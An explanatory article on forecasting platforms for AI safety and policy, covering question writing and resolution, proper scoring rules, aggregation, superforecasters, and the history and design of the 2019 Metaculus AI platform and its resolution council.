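# Forecasting platforms for AI safety and policy decisions: design, participants and incentives

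## How does a forecasting platform turn opinions into probabilities?

A forecasting platform is a website, or a standing survey, where many people say how likely they think particular future events are. Its organisers write the questions, collect a probability from each participant, combine the answers into a single number and, once the date in the question has passed, compare that number with what happened. Much of the early research on these platforms concerned geopolitics, but many of the questions are now about artificial intelligence. The results are useful to people who work on AI safety, fund it or make policy about it, because arguments about AI often use vague words like "soon" and "plausible". Two people can agree that an event is plausible when one means a 10% chance and the other means 70%. A probability attached to a dated event leaves less room for this kind of misunderstanding,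 and much of its value is that it can be checked against the outcome.

### One question, from wording to outcome

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. In the second round, the organisers asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution. Mathematicians had solved one by mid-2025.

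Most of the work of writing a forecasting question goes into its detailed rules, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives in full. The answer is Yes if there is a credible report from the Clay Institute that an AI found a solution, or that humans found one and testify that AI helped substantially. The help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably out of reach without AI. If there is no credible report, the answer is No. These rules are the question's resolution criteria, and the official decision under them is its resolution. Forecasters use the term operationalisation for turning a vague worry, such as whether AI is becoming good at research, into a question with a checkable answer.

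Each panellist then gives a probability for each date and writes out the reasoning, called a rationale. A common starting point is a base rate. One solution in 25 years, by anybody, is about 4% a year, or roughly 20% over the five and a half years to the end of 2030. A forecaster would then adjust upwards for fast progress in AI, and downwards because humans might solve the next one alone. The median expert gave 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, though the match with the base rate for 2030 doesn't show that the panel reasoned this way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer suggested that one solved problem out of seven wasn't much to go on. The forecaster replied that the question hadn't felt harder than others, and that only people's eventual accuracy would show whether it was.

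On September 8, 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems by finding a singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). That looks like a Yes for all three dates, but officially it may not be. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute won't consider a solution until a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept it, so the earliest possible date is autumn 2028. Read literally, the 2027 version of the question could resolve No even though the solution was announced more than a year before the deadline. This isn't certain, because the Forecasting Research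 Institute is also a resolution body for the question and might accept an earlier statement from Clay. Either way, the panel was forecasting whether an institute would report a solution, which depends on the institute's rules as well as the mathematics.

### Grading the forecast

Once a question has resolved, the organisers apply a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. For yes/no questions, LEAP uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If the 2030 version of the Millennium question resolves Yes, the median expert's forecast of 20% will also score 0.64.

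Some papers add up the squared gaps for both "happens" and "doesn't happen", which doubles every score. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) does this, so its scores run from 0 to 2. Readers can easily misread a comparison between two studies if only one of them uses the doubled scores.

Squaring the gap avoids a problem with the obvious alternative, which is to award each forecaster the probability they gave to whatever happened. That rule rewards exaggeration, so the organisers would end up collecting exaggerated forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the guide to scoring on one of the largest forecasting sites, demonstrates this with the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. A forecaster who honestly says 17% earns 0.72 on average under this rule, while one who says 5% earns 0.80.

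The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)²; otherwise it is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term depends only on the forecaster's belief. The other term is zero when q = p and positive everywhere else, so the expected score is lowest when the report matches the belief. A rule with this property is called "proper". Reporting anything other than the belief raises the expected score by exactly (q − p)². Someone who believes 80% expects a score of 0.16 for reporting 80%, 0.17 for reporting 90% and 0.20 for reporting 100%.

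Small distortions in a forecast therefore lower the forecaster's average score only slightly. The proof assumes that the forecaster wants the best average score. A large prize for first place can make that assumption false, as a later section discusses.

The other common rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. It is also proper, because a forecaster who believes p and reports q has an expected score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), whose slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by about 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0% scores minus infinity if the event happens, which is why Metaculus only accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

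A question with a deadline, such as "Will AI do X before 2030?", can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the question's full planned duration. If it stopped counting at resolution, people could raise their scores by predicting nearly 100% early on and lowering their forecasts later. The site therefore scores the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero and includes them in the average, so forecasters who were right are sometimes puzzled by how small their scores are.

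### Questions with a number for an answer

Many AI questions are about an amount or a date. For example, LEAP's panel forecast the best AI score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The forecast can be a distribution, a curve that spreads 100% of the probability over the possible answers. The log score is then the logarithm of the curve's height at the true value. The chance baseline is a uniform distribution, a flat line on which every answer in the range is equally likely.

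In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the flat line of a uniform forecast has a height of 0.01 per percentage point and a log score of −4.6. A forecaster whose curve had a height of 0.03 at 40.7 would have scored −3.5, which is better than the uniform forecast by 1.1, the logarithm of three. A narrower peak in the right place would have scored higher, and the same peak centred on 70 would have scored much lower than the uniform forecast. To make results easier to read, Metaculus publishes a "Baseline score", rescaled so that the uniform forecast gets 0.

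Beating the baseline on a single question is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Muehlbacher, commenting on an analysis of Metaculus' AI forecasts, pointed out that a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a uniform one only two times in three. The uniform forecast scores better when the sum is 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 or 12. The perfect forecaster does better over many throws, but AI questions aren't repeated many times.

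LEAP uses a simpler rule for numerical questions. Panellists usually name three values: one they think the truth has a 25% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 75% chance. The rule penalises each unit of overshoot three times as heavily as a unit of undershoot for the lowest value, and does the reverse for the highest. Panellists minimise their expected penalty by reporting these quantiles honestly, so this rule is also proper.

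### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is the basic requirement for anyone who wants to act on a forecast, because it lets them use "70%" at face value in a cost-benefit calculation.

Calibration isn't sufficient, though. If half of a hundred questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, but gives no information about which events are more likely. Another forecaster says 90% on half the questions and 10% on the rest, and 90% of the first group and 10% of the second resolve Yes. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better score of 0.09 because they are better at distinguishing the events that will happen from those that won't. A platform has to be good at that too.

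Measuring calibration also takes many questions. One resolved question provides almost no evidence about whether 20% was the right probability. Ten questions about ten benchmarks are not ten independent tests if one good model can raise all ten scores. Metaculus sometimes gives strongly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments for this kind of reason.

### Why averaging helps

The number a platform publishes is usually an aggregate forecast, a single figure computed from everyone's answers. Mellers and colleagues note that if people err independently, some too high and some too low, the errors should balance out when combined. With the Brier score, the gain can be calculated exactly, because the score of the average forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. If three people forecast 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, they score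 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of about 0.117. Their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is lower by the variance, about 0.027.

The average forecast does at least as well as its contributors do on average, and the gain grows with their disagreement. It can still do worse than the best contributor. Averaging also doesn't correct errors that everyone shares. If every forecaster is 20 points too low, the average is too. Copying makes shared errors worse, so many Metaculus tournament questions hide the crowd's forecast for an initial period.

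A platform's estimate depends on how it combines individual forecasts. In clearthis and Caracoa's Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, the 73 forecasters had a median of 1.0% for the period before July 2025, but a few high answers raised the mean to 2.8%. Platforms often prefer the median because outliers barely move it, and Murphy and colleagues say that it performs well across many settings. Either figure can hide disagreement. LEAP's estimate for 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%. A funder might care more about that disagreement than about the 60%.

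Organisers can also give more weight to forecasts from people with good records. Atanasov (2023) cites work suggesting that the forecasters' skill may matter more than the method of combining their answers.

### Where superforecasters come from

The evidence for that kind of skill comes largely from US intelligence. Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ran a forecasting competition with five teams and a control group (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). According to its official description, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, the programme aimed to find better ways to elicit, weight and combine the judgments of many analysts. Participants answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office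 before 2012.

The winner was the Good Judgment Project, a team that included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. After the first year it put its 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. If their success had been due to luck, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of that. On the 0-to-1 scale, their forecasts from a question's first week scored about 0.13, against 0.19 to 0.23 for the project's other groups. A follow-up paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that they kept up their accuracy two years in a row.

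Some of the gap may be due to teamwork, since the superforecasters worked together and most of the others did not (a later section covers the experiments on teamwork). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's win over the simple average of the crowd to training, teams and markets, better aggregation algorithms, and the elite groups. When IARPA released the project's data in 2017, it highlighted the finding that an average of the historically most accurate forecasters beats individuals. Questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, so the results are good evidence of skill at forecasting world politics a few months ahead, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of AI in 2040.

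### Three kinds of platform

A tournament site, such as Metaculus, lets anyone with an account forecast, revise and comment, and ranks people by score. It can host many questions at once. 293 people took part in Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved No. A decision-maker gets a public number that changes with the news, and often some of the arguments behind it, but has little control over who answers. Tournament sites are weaker on distant questions. Entrants in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* tournament had to answer questions reaching more than two years ahead to qualify for prizes, but those answers didn't affect their rank because the organisers would pay out before the outcomes were known.

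In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If the price is 31 cents and a trader thinks the true chance is 40%, buying brings an expected profit of 9 cents, and the purchase pushes the price up. The price thus combines the traders' opinions, with more weight on people willing to stake more. Mantic's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, a copy of a market on the play-money site Manifold, shows 31%. LEAP's experts gave 20% for a later deadline. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the market requires a single AI system to produce the accepted proof, whereas LEAP also counts substantial assistance, and the figures may date from different times. Markets are fast and reward traders for correcting a bad price. But traders don't have to explain their trades, and when few people are trading, one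 of them can move the price a long way.

An expert panel is a fixed group of selected people who answer a series of surveys. LEAP's first three rounds drew on 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The organisers pay for participation and add prizes for accuracy. A policymaker can see what kinds of people gave which answers, read their reasons, and see whether the same people change their minds over time. But LEAP covers only five or six questions a month, and the experts alone cost up to $2,000 each per year.

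## What was the 2019 platform for AI safety organisations designed to do?

Metaculus AI, a small platform from 2019, combined two of these types. It was a private instance, or closed copy, of the tournament site Metaculus. It used the same software, but its organisers chose who could join, as they would for an expert panel. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber ran it. On January 30, 2019, they posted an invitation to forecasters on a discussion forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

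The platform was designed to support the decisions of AI safety and policy organisations, according to Lagerros's *Inviting EA forecasters to AI forecasting platform* (2019). It was the first step in a wider project to use forecasting for decisions about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The site was already live, and its users included superforecasters and researchers from OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. Lagerros didn't claim that OpenAI itself consulted the forecasts.

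### Saving researchers' time

Lagerros explained the design most clearly in an application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term future. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) includes an excerpt. Lagerros wanted AI safety and policy researchers to have "direct access to a base of superforecaster-equivalents", people about as accurate as superforecasters. The work would also go to "aspiring EAs with smaller opportunity costs but excellent calibration". A busy researcher would bring a question to the site, and well-calibrated people whose time had less valuable alternative uses would research it.

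Whether it is worth handing a question to forecasters depends on how long each step takes. Suppose a researcher would need six hours to reach a decent estimate alone, but only one hour to explain the question and half an hour to read the answer. Handing it over saves the researcher four and a half hours. If eight forecasters then work on it together for 90 minutes, they use twelve hours in total. The arrangement is then worthwhile only if an hour of the forecasters' time is worth less than about 38% of an hour of the researcher's, if their answer is better, or if several researchers want the same answer. If explaining the question takes five hours instead of one, the researcher saves only half an hour, so much depended on the "minimal overhead" that Lagerros promised.

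In line with this plan, Lagerros invited applications from people with either a strong forecasting record on any subject or experience of thinking quantitatively about AI progress. A good election forecaster could therefore apply without knowing much about AI.

### Prizes and Sunday workshops

Every two weeks the organisers offered $400 and $200 to the two best commenters. They paid for reasoning rather than accuracy, which let them judge a comment within days instead of waiting until 2021 to score a forecast about that year. In *The AI Fermi Prize* (2019), Lagerros described a good commenter as someone who substantially helps to track and improve forecasts of AI progress, for instance by explaining a prediction or building a model. The organisers picked the winners at their sole discretion.

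There were four rounds, the last ending on March 23, 2019. The full prizes totalled $2,400 across all four, not much more than the $2,000 a single LEAP expert can cost in a year. The organisers split the second prize in the first two rounds, and the two people who shared it in the second round got $100 each, according to Metaculus' *AI Fermi Prize Round 2 winners* (2019).

The online workshops were modelled on the team meetings of the Good Judgment Project, which the organisers considered one of the main reasons for that project's accuracy. The schedule in Metaculus' *Weekly forecasting sessions* (2019) actually has them two weeks apart, on Sundays:

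| Date in 2019 | Topic |
|---|---|
| February 10 | Superhuman play at the video game StarCraft for under $10,000 |
| February 24 | Policy implications of GPT-2, OpenAI's new language model; a second group discussed automated search for AI designs |
| March 10 | Research progress at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation |
| March 24 | Whether OpenAI LP, OpenAI's new for-profit company, would use large increases in computing power for safety work |
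| April 7 | OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, and what progress in games implies about the arrival of human-level AI |
| April 21 | How far better algorithms would reduce the practice needed to train OpenAI Five |

Some of these topics were close to real decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund recommended $50,000 for MIRI that spring, and a funder could use a forecast of MIRI's research progress when making such a grant. The questions about games were further removed from decisions. The price of a superhuman StarCraft player matters to a policymaker mainly as an indicator, perhaps a weak one, of how quickly expensive AI abilities become cheap.

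The organisers split the February 24 session into two groups to meet demand, but the numbers were small. In May 2019 they were trying out a more structured format, which about 20 people had used over the previous weeks. *AI Forecasting online workshop*, an invitation to a 90-minute session on May 17, welcomed people with no forecasting experience because the organisers wanted to see how the format worked for people from different backgrounds. The requirement in January had been much stricter.

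### Who paid for it

The project had three funders. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on existential risk, covered its direct expenses. EA Grants, a programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid Lagerros a half-time salary. Lagerros then dropped out of a master's degree to work on the platform full time. After running into what he called logistical issues with other grantmakers, he asked the Long-Term Future Fund to help with food, board, travel and some financial security for about the next twelve months. The fund granted $27,000.

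Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, knew that Lagerros had helped run an effective altruism conference in 2016 and had written essays that Habryka found thoughtful. He also liked the people Lagerros was working with. But he wrote that he "did not assess the grant in detail". BERI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at Oxford, had already looked into the project, and Habryka was happy to fill the gap they had left. This was a reasonable way to handle a small grant needed for administrative reasons, but it makes the fund's decision little independent evidence that the design was sound.

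Habryka referred readers to his comments on two larger grants in the same round for the general case for forecasting platforms. Each was for $70,000. One went to Anthony Aguirre to expand Metaculus, and the other to Ozzie Gooen for work that included Foretold, a new forecasting application. Together with Lagerros' grant, they came to $167,000, or 19% of the round. Habryka cited Robin Hanson's work on prediction markets and Philip Tetlock's more recent work, which he said showed that a simple prediction platform could outperform institutions like the CIA. However, Tetlock's results came mostly from questions about world politics.

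Habryka had doubts about both larger projects. Metaculus had about 10,000 registered users and more than 120,000 predictions, but nobody was working on it full time, and he expected it to struggle without a dedicated team or at least one committed leader. He also worried that it was competing with the better-resourced Good Judgment Project. He wasn't confident enough to recommend the full $150,000 that Aguirre had asked for, and hoped that Metaculus would use the smaller grant to hire someone to lead it.

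His main worry about Foretold was that people wouldn't use it. PredictionBook, an earlier forecasting site, had struggled to attract users. Gooen's previous product was Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which every cell can hold a probability distribution. It was well made but had faltered for lack of users and paying customers. Habryka didn't think these failures should count too heavily against new attempts, because he expected many failed experiments on the way to a good platform and because the Good Judgment Project had kept many forecasters.

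There was some sign of demand for private forecasting. In *Introducing Foretold.io*, Ozzie Gooen reported that several effective altruist organisations already made forecasts internally, nearly all of them in improvised Google Docs, and that the lack of easy private spaces seemed to be one of the main obstacles. Metaculus AI offered a private space and had a full-time organiser, Lagerros. But the worry about finding users who would keep coming back applied even more to Metaculus AI than to Foretold, because it turned most people away and so had fewer chances to find them.

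### What the design took for granted

Metaculus AI could improve a decision only if many things went right, starting with the wording of the question. A researcher's concern had to keep its meaning once it was given a date and resolution criteria. For example, a policy researcher might want to know whether OpenAI LP would spend its extra computing power on safety. To score a forecast about that, somebody has to define safety work and find out how much computing power went into it.

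The organisers also assumed that forecasting skill carries over to AI. A superforecaster who has never trained a neural network may not know which past cases are a good guide. AI researchers on the same site could fix this if they explained what they knew as well as adding their own forecasts to the average.

Paying for comments only helps if the comments make other people's forecasts more accurate. The judges had to choose winners before most of the outcomes were known, so they could have rewarded clear, original comments that turned out to be wrong. The money also may not have motivated much effort, since someone who spent ten hours on comments for a one-in-ten chance of winning $400 would expect to earn $4 an hour. The prizes probably worked better as recognition for people who already wanted to help.

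The case for the workshops relied on a comparison with the Good Judgment Project, whose elite teams worked together over long periods. An online session every two weeks with whoever signs up is a weaker form of collaboration. Discussion can also spread one persuasive person's mistake to the whole group.

The platform needed enough people to keep forecasting after the novelty wore off, and someone to keep resolving the questions, perhaps for years after the grants ran out. Someone at an AI safety organisation also had to see the forecast before making a decision and be willing to change course because of it. This step may be the easiest to overlook, since accounts, comments and predictions are much easier to count than changed decisions.

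### What happened to the platform

Lagerros announced that the prizes would take a "brief hiatus" after the fourth round and would probably return in some form. The organisers then moved towards building tools that other forecasting projects could use. Working as a company called Parallel, they produced a dictionary of AI terms with help from Metaculus AI's users (Lagerros and Goldhaber, *Technical AI Forecasting Dictionary*). Terraform and Goldhaber added a council of experts to help resolve questions and a database of 76 questions (*AI Forecasting Infrastructure*). Lagerros, who posts on the EA forum as jacobjacob, credited grants from BERI and the Long-Term Future Fund with making much of his writing possible. He later experimented with using forecasters to support general research.

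Metaculus AI had its own subdomain, a separate section of Metaculus' website. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes a series of AI questions that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020 on a separate subdomain, probably the same one, and never published on the main site. When Charles Dillon collected Metaculus' AI questions for *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021), he found 90 on the AI subdomain that weren't in the main site's AI category. A quarter of the way through each question's life, the median question on the subdomain had 12 predictions, compared with 39 on the main site.

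If each prediction came from a different person and the errors were independent, the typical random error in an average of 12 predictions would be about 1.8 times that in an average of 39, since √(39/12) ≈ 1.8. Carefully chosen forecasters could make up for this only if their individual errors were about 45% smaller than those of the people on the main site.

Maintenance was a clearer failure. The person who wrote many of the unresolved questions told Dillon that he intended to resolve up to 40 overdue ones on the subdomain within a few weeks. Eighteen months later he hadn't, so forecasters had received no scores on those questions, and nobody could use the questions to check how good the platform's forecasts were.

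There is little public evidence on whether the forecasts helped anyone. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed 23 grants from two of the fund's rounds, including the round that funded Lagerros. Eleven had gone at least as well as expected, six had gone worse, and there was very little information on the other six. Sempere left out five more because of possible conflicts of interest and published individual verdicts on only two grants, neither for forecasting, so it isn't clear whether Lagerros' grant was among the 23 or how it was rated. Sempere also found that some grantees with little to show online had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Similarly, a researcher might have read a forecast on the private platform and changed a plan without writing about it.

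## How is a policy concern turned into a question that can be scored?

The organisers of Metaculus AI found that a single good question could take many hours to write. They thought most earlier public questions about AI had serious flaws, as did many of their own. After about a year of this work, they called operationalisation an unsolved problem.

### Importance against precision

Whether AI "take-off", the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world, will be slow matters a great deal to policymakers, because a gradual change would give governments time to respond. But nobody could score answers to the question "Will there be a slow take-off?", because people disagree about what counts as slow.

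A more precise version is whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Economists could settle this from statistics. At 3% growth the world economy takes about 23 years to double, while a four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year. If the four-year doubling comes first, people will see the economy changing dramatically before the most extreme growth begins. But forecasters might get no feedback for decades.

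The last question was whether anyone would build a StarCraft II program by the end of 2020 that was as strong as DeepMind's AlphaStar but used less than $10,000 of publicly available computing power. Forecasters could research the costs and get a score within two years, but the answer is only loosely connected to the speed of take-off.

One response is to ask many precise questions around each vague one, but this can require a very large number of questions. AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, had published roughly 140 articles. The organisers guessed that this was a tenth of what the group needed, and that each article contained between 1 and 30 uncertain claims. That gives 1,400 to 42,000 uncertainties, whereas the Good Judgment Project answered about 500 questions in four years.

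### How questions go wrong

The simplest fault in a forecasting question is a term with several meanings. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) reports that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five operationalisations of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). "Existential risk" can mean human extinction or the loss of much of humanity's potential, and it's unclear how to measure potential.

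Clearly worded resolution criteria can still fail to cover some cases. Suppose a question resolves Yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. If an article then reports that the software makes fewer errors in a few settings, such as human resources meetings, but more in most others, the criteria don't establish whether the question resolves Yes.

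In other cases the criteria give a definite answer that has nothing to do with the original concern. The organisers called this spurious resolution. The question "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" is presumably about governments taking control of powerful AI, but it could resolve Yes if the US government nationalised General Motors to rescue its car business, because General Motors has a self-driving car research division. A question about deaths in the South China Sea, adapted from one the Good Judgment Project used, could resolve Yes because a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat.

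A question can also lead forecasters to research the wrong thing. One question was about when an AI with no hardcoded knowledge would play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. The date depended mostly on whether anyone with enough money and skill would bother to try, although the question looks like one about planning and physical reasoning. Few people seemed interested in the annual Angry Birds competition, and performance had even declined over the years. The organisers called this a trivial pathway. LEAP's Millennium Prize question has a mild form of the same problem, because the Clay Institute's two-year wait could determine the answer for 2027.

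Badly chosen numbers can make a question useless. Asking whether global investment in AI research will be below $100 trillion in 2021 is uninformative, since that is about the size of the world economy. Thresholds between $30 billion and $1 trillion would have been more interesting. Similarly, a few odd jobs are hard to automate for uninteresting reasons, so a question about when machines could do 100% of jobs might have a very different answer from one about 99.999%.

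On some questions, forecasters can improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose the question is whether the world will end in 2024. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q is scored only if the world survives, so the expected Brier penalty is (1 − p)q². This is lowest at q = 0 whatever the forecaster believes, so the best strategy is to enter the lowest number the site allows. Sempere points out a milder version of the problem, in which AI brings unimaginable wealth and a forecasting prize is therefore worth much less to the winner. This gives forecasters a reason to lean towards No.

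A published forecast can also change the outcome. If the forecast risk is high, people may act to reduce it, and the forecast then looks wrong. A platform can avoid this by asking for the probability if nobody acts, but it can't score the answer once someone has acted.

### When does a Yes mean what it should?

Allan Dafoe, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave two conditions for an accurate indicator in *AI Governance* (2018). Let E be the important event, or something close to it, and let Y mean that the forecasting target has been reached. Dafoe wanted

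P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1 and P(Y | E) ≈ 1.

In words, the target should almost never be reached unless the event happens, and almost always if it does. The General Motors case is a false alarm, which breaks the left-hand condition. If a government controlled an AI company through secret contracts without owning it, that would be a miss, which breaks the right-hand condition.

For rare events, false alarms do more damage than misses. Suppose E has a 10% chance, and the question resolves Yes 90% of the time when E happens and No 90% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of a Yes is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, and only half of those Yeses come with the event. A policymaker who read the 18% as the chance of E would overestimate it by almost a factor of two. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% raises the share of Yeses that come with the event from 50% to 91%, while the same cut in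 the miss rate raises it only to 52%.

Dafoe also said questions should be unambiguous enough to pass Tetlock's "Clairvoyance Test", so that a clairvoyant could answer them without first asking what they mean. Their near-term probabilities shouldn't all be tiny, because people learn little when a series of 1% events fails to happen. Success on short-term questions should be evidence of success on long-term ones, and the set should cover different routes to the important event with little overlap.

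It's hard to satisfy all of these at once. The questions most closely tied to catastrophe tend to have low short-term probabilities or distant deadlines, while questions about next year's benchmark results are easy to score but often noisy indicators.

### A shared dictionary

Parallel, the company that grew out of Metaculus AI, tried to make good questions easier to write by letting people reuse each other's work. Parallel Forecast's *Dictionary v0.3.0*, from 2019, defines 24 terms, many with examples and non-examples. Its definition of AI safety research, for instance, includes work by the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, excludes research on algorithmic bias, and marks explainable AI as unclear. A question about how much computing power OpenAI would use for safety needs a definition like this to settle which work counts.

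The entry for training compute, the computing power used to train a system, excludes runs that researchers use to choose a design or tune its settings. Without this rule, two people could report very different totals for the same project.

Writers could add a version number to a question to show which edition of the dictionary applied. Parallel could then improve a definition without changing what earlier forecasters had agreed to predict. A symbol marked any term used in a non-standard way.

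A precise definition can still be a poor match for the policy concern. The dictionary defines a job as "automatable" once a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee, after up to six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. That might suit a researcher studying what AI can do, but it would mislead a labour ministry, because no employer would replace a worker with something 10,000 times as expensive. The dictionary also takes its list of jobs from US labour statistics, so in 2019 "web developer" counted as a job but "data scientist" didn't.

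### A council to decide hard cases

Definitions can't settle a question if nobody runs the relevant test. Suppose that in 2000 a forecaster predicted that by 2020 an AI could reach superhuman level at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go this way, could very plausibly have done it. But as far as the organisers knew, nobody had bothered to build an Othello version, so under a strict reading the forecast would count as wrong.

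Parallel set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical expertise in AI. On a question about Othello, they could decide with more than 95% confidence whether someone using 2020 technology would have succeeded if they had tried. They could also compare results when researchers had moved from one benchmark to another, or judge how plausible a safety research agenda looked after three years.

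The plan was for the council to start with at least five members, each with at least the technical background of a PhD student. They would meet about once a quarter and decide yes/no questions by majority vote. Any forecasting project could apply through Parallel Forecast's *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request* form and was promised a reply within a week on whether the council could take the case.

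### One question with three ways to resolve Yes

The database of 76 questions combined these tools. Each question came with detailed resolution criteria, and the authors rated how well it avoided the usual faults. One that they rated highly was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. It would resolve Yes if any of these held:

1. There was a credible report of a neural model scoring at least 70% on a set of problems from a 2019 DeepMind paper.
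2. The council judged it 95% likely that a sufficiently competent lab could build such a model if it tried.
3. A neural model did something on another benchmark that the council judged equally impressive, with 95% confidence.

The report in the first criterion is the easiest evidence to check. The second criterion deals with the Angry Birds problem, since the question can now resolve Yes even if there is little interest in the exam. The third covers the possibility that other benchmarks become more popular. Together, the criteria bring the question closer to whether AI has reached a certain level of mathematical ability, which a policymaker might want to know.

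The drawback is that forecasters now also have to predict how the council will rule. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a direct report. If a strict council would find one of the other criteria met in 10% of the remaining cases, the chance of a Yes is 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 46%. If a lenient council would do so in 50% of them, the chance is 70%. Two forecasters who agree about AI could therefore differ by 24 percentage points because they disagree about how strict the council will be.

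The 95% threshold also makes doubtful cases more likely to resolve No. If the council is 90% sure that a lab could build the model, and no other criterion is met, the question resolves No even though the ability probably exists. Members didn't have to justify their votes, which would have made it harder for forecasters to learn how they reasoned, but Parallel planned to add the verdicts to the dictionary so that precedents would build up.

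A model could also meet the criteria by doing well on the chosen problems without being good at mathematics. When many teams compete on one benchmark, the winner may be the model that best fits the benchmark's quirks. The authors admitted that they had no good standard way to handle this.

### Forecasting what a researcher will conclude

If forecasters can predict a council's verdict, they can also predict the verdict of one trusted evaluator. Organisers can therefore ask about things that are hard to define, such as how promising a research plan is. The evaluator studies the matter and gives a verdict, and the organisers score the forecasters against it.

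The evaluator can check a random sample of the questions. If forecasters don't know which ones she will check, they have a reason to answer all of them honestly. Suppose there are 100 questions and she checks 8. Paying up to $12.50 for a forecast on each checked question gives the same expected reward as paying up to $1 on each of the 100. If she keeps the sample at 8, adding questions increases the forecasting budget but not her workload.

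*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a 2019 test of this idea. The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the reliability of books by investigating a few of their claims. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the Industrial Revolution, plus one about the reliability of the whole book. One claim was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did.

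Van Nostrand spent three minutes on an initial estimate for each claim. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. Her answers were distributions because she was unsure both how likely a claim was to be true and how much her mind would change with more research. She then spent six hours on eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. She could read the forecasters' sources and arguments, but not their predictions or opinions until she had reached her own conclusions. She didn't change any of her conclusions after seeing the predictions.

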